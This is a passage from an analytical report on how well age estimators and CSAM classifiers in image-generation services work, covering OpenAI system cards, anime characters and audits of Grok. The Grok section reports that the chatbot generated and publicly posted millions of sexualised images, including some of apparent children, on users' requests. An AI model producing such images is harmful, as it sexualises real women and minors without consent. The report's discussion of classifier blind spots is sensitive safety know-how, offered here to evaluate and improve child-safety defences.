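Studies also disagree about whether a yes-or-no output works better than a threshold on the estimated age. Gaul and colleagues' yes-or-no outputs did better, but Hanaoka and colleagues found no such advantage for any algorithm in NIST's original evaluation. The benefit may depend on how developers train the yes-or-no output, so it is risky to assume that a dedicated under-18 classifier is better than an ordinary age estimator.

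### False alarms on adult pornography

All the tests so far used mainly non-sexual pictures. Morais and colleagues tested their pipeline for false positives on four image collections without CSAM, including one of about 2 million images for training pornography detectors.

Some of the mistakes had no obvious explanation, but many others came from the age threshold of 20. The pornography classifier also tended to flag low-resolution pictures and pictures that showed a lot of bare skin.

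A single false positive rate for the whole pipeline combines mistakes about age with mistakes about sexual content. It therefore doesn't show whether the system flags 20-year-olds much more often than 40-year-olds, which is what a service that allows adult content would most need to know.

The pornography classifier's accuracy also depended on the test images. In the team's earlier work, the design they chose was 99.97% accurate on one set of adult pornography and ordinary pictures, but 86.9% accurate on another set, which had low-resolution images. A near-perfect score on one collection is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on the pictures a particular service produces.

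### What these image sets leave out

Almost none of these sets contain age-ambiguous sexual images, which are the hardest for an adult-content service to classify. NIST uses official portraits, and the children in the other sets appear in ordinary pictures. The pornography that Morais and colleagues used showed only adults. Kireev and colleagues left the pictures their annotators disagreed on out of their tests.

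It is hard to say how much worse the estimators would do on the missing images. Sexual images often have unusual poses, strong expressions and hidden faces, all of which increase errors. But a generated picture can be sharper and better lit than a border photograph, and a visible body gives some estimators more information. The benchmarks don't show which effect is larger. It seems safer to assume that error rates on these images are higher than the benchmark rates, especially for systems that rely on faces.

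Generated portraits alone cannot fill the gap. A researcher could prompt a generator for people of particular ages and compare those ages with an estimator's results. But if the prompt specifies a 25-year-old and the estimator returns 19, either the generator made the person look too young or the estimate is too low. Only human viewers could judge which, and they would often disagree when the person looks close to 18.

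Part of the missing test could be done without illegal material. Researchers could collect lawful sexual images of adults with documented ages, including many who look young, and measure how often each estimator puts them under 18. Cattaneo and colleagues did this with human judges and photographs of 11 women. A larger test of software would give a false positive rate for young-looking adults. Measuring the matching false negative rate would require sexual images of 16- and 17-year-olds, which most researchers cannot lawfully hold.

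## What developers' own tests show

Companies that run image generators can test their safety checks on material that outside researchers rarely see, such as users' uploads. OpenAI has published a series of these tests since December 2024. The first two measured how often a classifier confused adults with minors. Most of the later ones measured how often the whole service let through a picture that broke any of its rules, so they are much less useful for judging age estimates.

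### Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI launched Sora, a video generator, with a classifier that checked uploaded pictures for people under 18 and text for references to minors. Sora did not animate uploaded pictures of realistic children, and it applied stricter limits on sexual and violent content when a text prompt asked for a child. OpenAI allowed cartoon and other fictitious children in non-sexual videos, so the classifier was supposed to label them "not child".

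OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the results for 4,974 test images. The percentages in this table come from its counts.

| Image shows | Images | Labelled "child" | Share labelled "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |

The card's percentages for the two adult rows appear to be swapped. It gives an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but calculating accuracy from the counts gives the reverse. A reader relying on the printed figures would think the classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of realistic adults, when it flagged 2.6%.

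Even the 2.6% miss rate for realistic children is low. But the card doesn't list the ages of the people in the pictures, so these results could hide a serious weakness near 18. If 100 of the realistic children were 16 or 17 and all 34 misses were among them, the classifier would have missed about a third of that age group. The card also doesn't specify whether the correct answers came from birth dates or from someone's judgment.

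OpenAI reports a precision of 81% for its classifier, counting every "child" label on anything other than a realistic child as a mistake. Of the 366 mistakes, 323 were images of fictitious children. In most of these, the classifier probably judged the age correctly but failed to recognise that the child was fictitious. On realistic images alone, its precision was 97.7%.

This classifier checked only what users supplied. Sora used other classifiers to check finished videos, and the card gives no age results for them. They examined two frames per second, so a 20-second video, the longest Sora could make, got 40 checks. If one flagged frame were enough to block a video, and each check had an independent 2.6% chance of mistaking an adult for a minor, the service would block about 65% of 20-second videos of adults. The true figure would be far lower, because neighbouring frames show the same face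 and tend to get the same result, but it would still be higher than the rate for a single image. Developers therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on still images will hold for video.

### GPT-4o: similar precision, many more adults flagged

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users could upload a photograph and ask for changes, but not if it showed a realistic child. To enforce this rule, OpenAI built a classifier based on the one for Sora. It labeled each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. If a picture showed both an adult and a child, the correct label was "child".

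OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives these results, from a test on nearly 4,000 images.

| Image shows | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The table doesn't include a false positive rate for adults, but the other figures are enough to estimate one:

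1. A recall of 0.97 means that the classifier correctly labelled about 1,080 of the 1,113 children.
2. Those 1,080 made up 80% of all its "child" labels, so there were about 1,350 "child" labels, of which about 270 were wrong.
3. A recall of 0.776 for adults means that about 206 of the 919 adults did not get the "adult" label.
4. The classifier failed to notice only about 1% of all the photorealistic people, or roughly 20. So at least 186 of those 206 adults must have been labelled "child".

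The false positive rate for photorealistic adults in GPT-4o's test was therefore between 20% and 22%, about eight times the rate in Sora's. Most of the wrong "child" labels in GPT-4o's test went to photorealistic adults, while most in Sora's went to fictitious children. Precision and recall for children were almost the same in the two tests, so comparing only those figures would miss the difference that matters most to an adult user.

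OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to label borderline people as children, and warns that it may flag younger-looking adults. This can't be the whole explanation, because tuning a classifier towards "child" should also raise its recall, and recall was slightly lower than in Sora's test. Either the new classifier was worse at telling adults from children, or the new test had more people who were hard to judge.

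The mix of ages in a test can produce a gap this large. Suppose a classifier flags half of all adults aged 18 to 21 and 1% of older adults. Its false positive rate would be 2.5% in a test where 3% of the adults are aged 18 to 21, and 20.6% in a test where 40% are. OpenAI gives no ages for either test, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from the classifier and how much from the pictures.

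For ChatGPT, a false positive meant that an adult couldn't edit a photograph. A service that used this classifier to check adult content would often wrongly refuse pictures of adults, especially if many users asked for people in their early twenties.

### The same system on three sets of prompts

OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's whole safety system, including the chat model's own refusals, across all of the company's content rules. Some prompts came from outside testers, others from software that wrote test conversations, and the rest reflected real use. OpenAI reported two kinds of error, shown here as failure rates.

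| Source of prompts | Result broke the rules | Acceptable request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by software | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The same system refused 17% of acceptable requests in one set and 0.7% in another, probably because people and programs that try to break a safety system also write acceptable prompts that closely resemble prohibited ones, while ordinary users mostly ask for things nobody would object to. A company could truthfully publish either figure. The 0.7% figure better predicts an average user's experience, and the 17% figure is more relevant to someone whose requests often resemble prohibited ones, as many requests for lawful adult content do.

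OpenAI's policy did not allow GPT-4o to produce erotic content. In a test built from 364 examples by human testers, the blocks on prompts and finished images left a failure rate of 2.9% for erotic content and wrongly refused 8.8% of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well cut the failure rate to 2.1% but raised wrong refusals to 11.6%.

OpenAI again published both kinds of error in September 2025, when it released Sora 2. The system blocked 96.0% of test videos that broke the rules on adult nudity and sexual content, and wrongly blocked 3.8% of acceptable ones. For videos that used a real person's likeness, the figures were 98.4% and 2.4%. The results table had no row for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI referred readers to the first Sora's system card for its measures against CSAM, and the age results in that card were nine months old.

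### Newer system cards with no figure for age

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the safeguards on the image model the company released in April 2026. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that broke its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. An AI grader decided which of the resulting pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI then checked how many of those its safeguards would have caught. The test covered the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws.

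| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

OpenAI also calculated the share of all generated images that were either harmless or blocked, which was 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. The checks missed a much larger share of the harmful images in thinking mode, but the overall figures are close because the thinking model often turned a harmful request into a harmless picture, leaving less for the checks to catch. A service that let users generate adult content would have to rely more on the checks.

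These figures aren't specific to age, but they suggest that the image check matters most for it. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 bad images, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. The prompt check would rarely help if a user asked for a 25-year-old and the generator drew someone who looked 16, because nothing in the prompt would break a rule. The image check's recall for sexual images of people who look under 18 could be well above or below its 87.3% recall across all categories.

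The grader is another limitation. It judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. If the grader estimates that a person is 22 when most people would say 16, it will probably do so all ten times. The test would then not count the picture as a bad image or record a miss, even though the picture reached the user. This is especially likely if the grader and the image check make the same mistakes about age. Human graders would disagree about some of these pictures, but their disagreement would be visible.

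In September 2026 OpenAI released two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for each type of content, including a "Sexual" category. A rule-breaking picture would have reached the user for 2.07% of the prompts in that category with the older Images 2.0, 1.04% with Flare and 0.52% with Sunburst.

The apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is based on very few bad pictures. All the percentages in the row fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean four bad pictures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often bad pictures got through was statistically significant. The row also combines sexual images of adults with any of minors, so it can't show whether the models' age judgments improved.

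Both cards mention that OpenAI runs several further evaluations of "higher-risk categories around minors", but neither gives the results. Nor does either card report wrong refusals, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4o and Sora 2. Every prompt in these tests was meant to break a rule, so the tests could not measure how often the system blocks lawful pictures of adults.

### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

The free CSAM classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 came with much better documentation. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes a model's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the United States, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases, so the tests could measure recall on real CSAM.

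The card breaks the results down by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

Misjudged ages may explain part of this. Several of the estimators that NIST tested overestimated the ages of East African girls more than those of other girls, and a classifier that mistook a Black teenager for an adult would miss the image. Other causes are possible, such as too few training images of Black children. A CSAM classifier gives no age estimate, so we can't tell from its recall alone which cause matters most. Rodriguez and colleagues add that American racial categories don't measure what people look like, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such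 as the British police's, probably perform differently.

OpenAI's comparison with its existing tool implies that precision nearly doubled, but it doesn't give a starting figure, so precision could have risen from 5% to about 10%, or from 40% to about 77%. It doesn't give recall either. If the old tool missed half of the abusive images, the new one misses about half too.

The figures from companies that tried the classifier early don't fill these gaps. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that the 72% precision at fal came from human review of images on a working service. That makes it more realistic than a laboratory result, but it covers only high-confidence flags. Newsroom America reports that the video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This ban rate doesn't measure precision, because a company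 may not ban someone even when a flag is correct, or may ban someone because of a mistaken flag.

Organisations that want the classifier must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free software for this. The requirement limits the harm from false positives if someone looks at the image before the service acts against the user. The figure from fal doesn't cover an image generator that uses the classifier to block pictures automatically and never reviews them.

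### What other developers publish

Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products have smaller or larger racial gaps than OpenAI's. This matters because two products dominate the market. Platforms that disclose which outside classifier they use to find new CSAM nearly always name Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API, according to Tech Policy Press.

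Thorn (2026) reports that its Safer software classified more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025, but we can't tell from this count how many of the files were CSAM and how many showed adults.

In July 2026 Thorn added three optional classifiers to Safer, for nudity, sexual content and "apparent maturity level". They could help reviewers distinguish doubts about age from doubts about sexual content. The maturity label would also be useful to a service that allows adult content, if it worked well for people who look about 18. Thorn's announcement gives no error rates for that group.

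Amazon's published figures show a precision of only 0.4% for its 2025 scan of AI training data. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training on them, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of suspected CSAM. Its reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon withdrew the rest. Amazon describes this as a scan for known CSAM, so most of the mistakes probably came from loose matching of digital fingerprints rather than misjudged ages. The case still shows that automatic reporting can produce mostly mistaken reports when real CSAM is rare and nobody reviews the flags first.

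### The case for publishing error rates

Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued for child-safety model cards in Tech Policy Press in April 2026, seven months before OpenAI released one. They wanted developers of CSAM classifiers to report error rates by age, gender, skin tone and region, and to give separate results for photographs and AI-generated images. Mitchell had helped propose model cards for AI in general in 2019, and such cards have since become common.

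Their argument is mainly practical. A company that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send more of them to human reviewers or add another check. Without that information, it may choose the wrong threshold or put its reviewers in the wrong place. François and colleagues say that organisations routinely abandon child-safety tools because they can't find out how well the tools work. Buyers often can't learn whether a product was trained on confirmed CSAM or assesses age and nudity separately.

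Besides the lack of competition, developers have reason to stay silent because publishing a weakness may attract criticism or lawsuits. OpenAI now has to defend its 61.3% figure, while a competitor with a worse one can keep it private. Rodriguez and colleagues accept this risk but argue that hiding a failure does not help the children it affects. Companies that buy classifiers could encourage disclosure by refusing to use any without published error rates.

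Despite worries that offenders could learn from published weaknesses, error rates for broad groups seem unlikely to help them much, because knowing that a classifier misses 15% of a category doesn't reveal which images it will miss. The same figures are very useful to a company deciding how many reviewers to hire.

The tests of Sora and GPT-4o put all adults in one group and all children in another, which is too coarse for choosing an age buffer. For a service that allows adult content, the most useful model card would include false positive rates for narrow bands of apparent age, such as 18 to 20 and 21 to 24, and recall for people who look 16 or 17. It would also need to include who judged those ages and how many images were in each band.

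Even a very detailed card would leave the developer in control of its own test. Such a test is good for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same images. Unfavorable results can also be convincing, because a company has little reason to choose images that make its product look biased. Good results are harder to trust, because a developer can get them by choosing easier images instead of building a better classifier. Results from companies that use different images can't be compared.

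NIST avoids this problem for age estimators by running every developer's algorithm on the same photographs. An organisation with lawful access to CSAM could do something similar, as the Polish hotline Dyżurnet did on a small scale for Gutfeter and colleagues. But confirmed CSAM probably includes few people who look 16 or 17, so the organisation would have to add such images deliberately, along with lawful sexual images of youthful-looking adults. It would also have to decide how to score images its analysts disagreed about.

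## How age estimation fails on drawings, cartoons and anime

Most of the tests described so far used photographs of real people. Drawings are harder to judge because the artist chooses every feature an estimator would treat as a sign of age, often for reasons unrelated to age. OpenAI's test of Sora included fictitious people, but its results don't show how well the classifier judged their ages.

### What artists leave out and what they exaggerate

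Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* that the shape of the face changes most between birth and adulthood, because parts of the skull grow at different rates. In adults, the biggest changes are in the skin, such as wrinkles, eye bags and age spots.

*The role of facial skin tone and texture* measured how much skin colour and texture help people judge age. In four experiments, 204 people judged realistic computer-made faces with and without these cues. Skin accounted for roughly 25% to 33% of their accuracy. It mattered far more for older faces, and without it people judged the age of 60-year-old faces no better than chance. Anime artists tend to give adults smooth, evenly coloured skin, which removes most of the evidence that someone is 40 rather than 20.

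Missing skin detail probably matters less for telling 17 from 19, since neither age has many wrinkles. Shape is the better guide there, but anime distorts shape too. *Facial cues to age perception using three-dimensional analysis* notes that the face grows larger relative to the head during childhood, and that viewers use this to judge age. The police employees whom Kloess and colleagues interviewed also looked at the eyes. One thought a girl in a photograph was young because her eyes were larger relative to her face than a grown woman's would be. Many anime adults have eyes at least that large and very small noses. An estimator trained on photographs would have learned such proportions mainly from children.

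Artists often enlarge the eyes to convey personality. According to *Designing Animated Characters for Children of Different Ages*, people see adults with larger eyes as younger, warmer, more honest and more naive. But a face can be cute without looking young. In *The impact of baby schema on perceived attractiveness, beauty, and cuteness*, which used portraits of people aged 18 to 24, eye size and relative forehead size affected how cute a face seemed, but apparent age did not. The narrow age range may explain part of this result.

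*From Pixels to Personas* (Liu, Pei and Zhu, 2026) analysed 126,347 portraits of anime characters from works released between 1917 and 2025. It found that faces have become softer and rounder, especially since the 2000s, while figures have become more slender, with more exaggerated proportions. These trends could push age estimates in opposite directions, because a round face suggests a child and a tall, slender body suggests an adult. Estimators that use only the face may therefore increasingly disagree with those that also use the body, though the study measured style, not age.

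Their study also suggests that software needs retraining to work on anime. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to predict the period a character came from. When they trained only a new final stage on anime, accuracy was 11.8%, below the 17.9% they would have got by always choosing the most common period. Retraining part of the network itself raised accuracy to 39.3%. Dating a drawing is a different task from judging a character's age, but an age estimator built for photographs may well have the same problem.

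### Does the software find the face?

In *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, Szasz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested face detection on award-winning American children's books. Google's standard face detector found 2,957 faces in the winners of the two oldest awards. A detector the researchers trained on 5,403 illustrated faces found 22,198, about 7.5 times as many, though some were false alarms. In a separate test, 93.4% of the trained detector's detections were correct, but it missed almost a quarter of the faces.

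Kireev and colleagues likewise attribute some of the misses by Amazon's estimator to fictional depictions of children. Their dataset includes cartoons and statues, but they don't report separate error rates for these, so it is unclear how much drawings contributed.

Face detection is probably the easiest part to fix, because developers can train on large sets of cartoon faces, such as the public iCartoonFace set of 91,163 faces. A detector that Szasz and colleagues trained on that set found 17,657 faces in the same books, but with more false alarms than their own. A service that lets users generate anime has little reason to rely on a face detector built for photographs.

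### Does the estimated age match what viewers see?

Even after the software finds a face, it can get the age wrong. Three research assistants labelled 980 faces from the books as infant, child, teenager, adult, senior or unsure, and Szasz and colleagues treated the most common label as correct. About 78% of the faces were illustrated and the rest were photographs. This table shows how often three models gave the correct label on 280 faces set aside for testing.

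| Training images | Child or adult | Five age groups |
|---|---|---|
| 700 faces from the children's books | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| Photographs from the UTKFace dataset | 66.1% | 29.4% |
| Photographs from the FairFace dataset | 73.4% | 56.5% |

These results are poor. If teenagers count as children, about 58% of the faces with a definite label were adults, so a program that always answered "adult" would have scored about 58% on a test with that mix. The best model scored only 15 percentage points higher.

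Training on the books didn't clearly help the network tell children from adults. The gap between 71.8% and 73.4% is small enough to be chance, and 700 images may be too few for a network to learn many drawing styles.

The UTKFace model tended to label characters as seniors, possibly because it treated drawn lines as wrinkles, though the researchers didn't test this. The result is surprising because people often assume that software will judge drawn adults to be too young and produce false positives. A model that judges drawn children to be too old would produce false negatives instead. A company therefore can't know which way its own estimator errs without testing it on the styles its users generate.

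None of these results measures how well models separate people just under 18 from people just over it. UTKFace's teenage group runs from 12 to 19, so a model could label every teenager correctly without being able to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

### Do viewers agree with each other?

For 116 of the 980 faces, the most common age label was "unsure". Szasz and colleagues measured the assistants' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two people. Kappa was 0.66 for whether a character was a child or an adult, and 0.52 for the five age groups. The assistants agreed more on the characters' gender (0.75) and race (0.60) than on their age group.

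A kappa of 0.66 here means any two assistants agreed on roughly 80% of the faces. By a rough calculation, a single assistant would have matched the majority label about 90% of the time, partly because their own label counts towards the majority. The best model matched it 73% of the time, so human disagreement explains only some of the models' errors.

Ganel and colleagues argue that researchers should separately measure how far the average guess is from a person's real age and how widely the guesses spread around that average. A drawn character has no real age, so researchers can measure only the spread. They could compare the average guess with the character's stated age, but a large gap might just mean that the artist drew an adult who looks 15.

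The spread may also depend on whether viewers know the style. For *Perception of Anime Cartoon Characters Depending on Their Visual Traits*, Öze and Esengöl (2025) showed four anime characters to 149 people who had studied design but didn't know the characters, and asked whether each character seemed good, bad or neutral. They concluded that people without "anime literacy" can misread a character's features even if they understand visual design. The survey didn't ask about age, but if the same holds there, a classifier's measured error rate on anime will depend on whether the people who labelled the test images watch anime.

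Agreement also varies greatly between characters, at least for voices. When *Kawaii Game Vocalics* (2023) asked listeners to sort video game characters into age groups by voice alone, 87% classed Ayaka from *Genshin Impact* as an adult, but only 43% chose the most popular answer for Princess Peach, "teen".

### What nobody has measured for anime

There appears to be no public benchmark for age estimation on anime. Kireev and colleagues reviewed age-estimation datasets in 2025 and found only one that went beyond photographs. Its images came from children's books, most of which look nothing like anime.

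Anime images are plentiful, but age labels for them are scarce. *DAF:RE* (Rios, Cheng and Lai, 2021) provides almost 500,000 images of more than 3,000 anime characters, labelled with the characters' names. Someone could look up the characters' stated ages, but a test based on those would not show how old the characters look.

Commercial tools don't solve this problem either. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation*, a guide to the company's classes for sexual content, the main classes for nudity and sexual activity treat drawings the same as photographs, while many narrower ones count only photographs. None of these classes estimates age, so a company could use them to identify a sexual drawing but not to estimate how old the character looks.

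SafetyKit found that OpenAI's new classifier had 90% recall on drawn and animated material, which is the most relevant recent figure. A service that allows drawn adult content also needs to know how often the classifier flags drawn adults.

Much of the missing research could use non-sexual pictures, which are lawful to collect. To study the race of anime characters, Lu (2009) proposed establishing what the artist intended and then asking audiences what they see. A study of age could do the same with several groups of viewers, including people who rarely watch anime, and then run age estimators on the same pictures. It would show how often the software's estimates differ from viewers' and how often viewers' estimates differ from the age the artist intended.

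### One character, three ways to judge her age

Suppose an anime picture shows a fully clothed woman at a desk in a classroom, and its caption gives her age as 25. Nine people guess her age without reading the caption, and each guesses a different whole number from 14 to 22. The average guess is 18, and four of the nine think she is a minor. Nobody would block this picture, because it isn't sexual, but it shows how different systems reach different ages.

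A face-based estimator crops the image to the face, so it doesn't use the classroom or the caption. It might not find a face at all. If it does, it might return 13 because of her large eyes, or 40 if it errs in the same direction as the UTKFace model. Even an estimate that matched the average viewer's would be 18, which passes at a threshold of 18 but fails if the threshold is raised to 25 as a buffer.

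A language model that reads only the caption would classify her as an adult, because the caption gives her age as 25. Without that number, it would have to rely on the caption's other words, and it might not treat a school setting as a sign that she is a minor. The caption classifier that Kireev and colleagues tested detected only 45.9% of the pictures with children, and one caption it misclassified was "group of high school students standing by locker".

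A careful human reader could reach the same answer as the caption model. *S-VoCAL* (2026) gives annotators rules for working out the ages of characters in books. They use a stated age if there is one, then comparisons with other characters, then words such as "boy" or "old man", and only then the character's situation, such as attending school or having a job. Under these rules, the classroom would not count because the caption states an age. This order makes sense for novels, where the author decides how old everyone is, but is much less suitable for a safety check, because the person who wrote the caption may be the person the check is meant to stop.

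A policy-reasoning model can use the picture, the caption and a written policy together. If the caption gives an adult age for a character who looks young, the model might detect whether she is marking essays at the teacher's desk or sitting in uniform among the pupils. If the policy requires judging by appearance and treating doubtful cases as minors, the model should classify her as a minor in both scenes. If the policy accepts a stated age that nothing in the picture contradicts, the model should classify the teacher as an adult and the pupil as a minor.

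The developer has to write the part of the policy that explains how to decide whether a drawn character is a minor. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for models of this kind, includes a general policy that blocks any sexualisation of minors. Its definition lists kinds of prohibited content but gives no method for making that decision.

### Should a character's stated age count?

Critics of relying on a character's stated age argue that it can excuse any drawing, because anyone can write "25" under a picture without changing what it shows. Fiction even has a stock character who looks like a child but is supposedly centuries old, which the fan wiki Tropedia lists as "Really Seven Hundred Years Old". If a high enough stated age always made a drawing acceptable, a service would in effect have no rule against drawings that sexualise children. The critics also reject the idea that drawings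 are harmless. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, a study of press reports, describes a judge who considered drawn material less serious than pictures of real children but still warned that it could "degrade and incite".

A stated age doesn't change how old a character looks, even if a studio published that age years ago for a well-known character. Defenders can reply that a published age is better evidence than one a user could make up on the spot, and it does suggest that the user didn't invent the age to get around a rule. But a studio can draw a childlike character and call her an adult just as easily as a user can.

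The defenders argue that judging by appearance condemns a whole art style. Artists give large eyes and smooth skin to characters of almost any age, and adding a few lines to an anime face can make the character look elderly. A strict rule based on faces could therefore ban sexual images of most anime women, including many whom regular viewers would recognise as adults. Szasz and colleagues' results partly support the defenders, because they show that software is unreliable on drawn faces.

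The face is weak evidence of age in a style that gives everyone large eyes, but artists still distinguish a mother from her daughter by height, body proportions, clothes and behaviour. So if a character looks like a child even beside the adults in her own series, the drawing style doesn't explain why.

The best arguments on both sides support a rule that considers the body, the setting and the character's conduct along with the face. English law already uses a similar test, the predominant impression that the whole image gives. Under such a rule, a character with an adult's proportions who runs a company would count as an adult even if she had large eyes, while one with a child's proportions in a primary school would count as a minor, whatever age a caption gave her.

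According to Tropedia, artists also draw some characters as older than they are supposed to be, sometimes so that they can put them in sexualised or violent scenes that would otherwise seem inappropriate. A service could therefore treat any character with a stated age under 18 as a minor, while still judging characters with a stated age of 18 or over by their appearance. This answers the critics' main objection, because a user would gain nothing by typing a higher age.

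A combined rule would still make mistakes. Some adults are short and slight, teachers work in schools, and a character can have an adult's body and behave like a child. Reviewers also have more to disagree about when they judge several features instead of estimating one age. No published test shows how often such a rule matches viewers' impressions of anime characters. A company should therefore test the rule on non-sexual drawings before adopting it, using both reviewers who know the style and reviewers who don't.

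## What audits of deployed systems and individual cases show

Benchmarks and developers' tests use images chosen in advance, whereas audits of deployed services examine what those services released to real users. Court cases and wrongful bans show how mistakes can harm individuals. Most of this evidence concerns minors whom a service failed to detect, because outsiders can often see the images a service released but almost never the ones it blocked.

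### Two samples of Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to sexualise photographs of women and children. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so outsiders could collect them. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

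AI Forensics published the first large audit, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It covers about 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. One of Google's Gemini models estimated the apparent age of the people in the images and classified at least one person as 18 or younger in 2% of them, or about 400.

AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes that 2% as people "appearing under 18", but the original category also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud reviewed the subset by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the sample, of young women or girls in minimal clothing, mostly swimwear or transparent clothes. That smaller figure is more relevant here.

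Bouchaud gives no margin of error. If the sample were random, the margin on the 2% would be about 0.2 percentage points either way, and the count of 30 would have a 95% range of roughly 20 to 43. But the report doesn't describe the sample as random, and Gemini's age estimates are probably a bigger source of error. A manual check of 100 images supported Gemini's figures on clothing, but there was no similar check on age. The median woman in the sample looked 22.5, so a small bias in Gemini's estimates could have moved many people across the age cutoff. The manual review would also have missed any minors whom Gemini had classified as older than 18.

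The second audit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), used a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool identified photorealistic sexualised images with an F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of 95%. Researchers then used an AI-assisted process to look for children and checked by eye that each person was "clearly under the age of 18". They counted 101 such images and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338 across X, among about 3 million sexualised images of people of any age.

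With a count of 101, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 82 to 123, or 19,000 to 28,000 images across X. Other uncertainties are harder to quantify. The word "clearly" leaves out many 16- and 17-year-olds, and the manual check, like Bouchaud's, could remove mistakes but not find children the software had missed. Both would make the estimate too low. But the researchers counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised, so many of the 101 may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The 23,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many sexualised images of obvious minors Grok posted, on a broad definition of "sexualised", but not of how much CSAM it made.

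| | Bouchaud | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images | About 20,000, with no content filter | 20,000, chosen at random from 4.6 million |
| First judgment of age | Gemini | AI-assisted process |
| What people checked | Images Gemini put at 18 or younger | Possible sexualised images of children |
| What they counted | Young women and girls in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of people clearly under 18 |
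| Result | 30 (0.15%) | 101 (0.5%) |

The second count is more than three times the first, too large a gap to be chance. Bouchaud's collection mostly covers the days before the surge, and the two audits counted different things. In a third analysis, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images and estimated that at least 41% of its posts were sexualised images of women. They made no estimate for children, so the widely quoted number of children rests on a single sample.

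That sample gives a rough base rate from a real service, which is rare. Of its 12,995 sexualised images, 101 clearly showed minors, or about 0.8%. The earlier precision example assumed 0.1%. At 0.8%, the same classifier, with 97% recall and a 2.6% false positive rate, would have a precision of about 23% instead of 3.6%. I would not apply this figure to other services, though.

 Grok's users were mostly altering other people's photographs, and the sample contains only what got past whatever checks Grok had.

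Neither audit provides much evidence about errors near age 18. Some of the people in Bouchaud's subset looked younger than five, and the second audit counted only obvious minors. Almost any working check for children should have stopped those images, whereas better age estimation for 17-year-olds would not have. Many of Bouchaud's examples were edits of photographs that teenagers had posted of themselves. A check on the original photograph, like the one OpenAI built for GPT-4o, could have caught some of these before Grok generated an image.

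### How X and xAI responded

Neither company answered The New York Times' requests for comment on the estimates. Early news coverage quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two girls with estimated ages of 12 to 16, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and xAI itself had said nothing for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The apology is therefore not a finding by xAI about what went wrong or how old the girls looked.

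On 3 January Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues reported at the time that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

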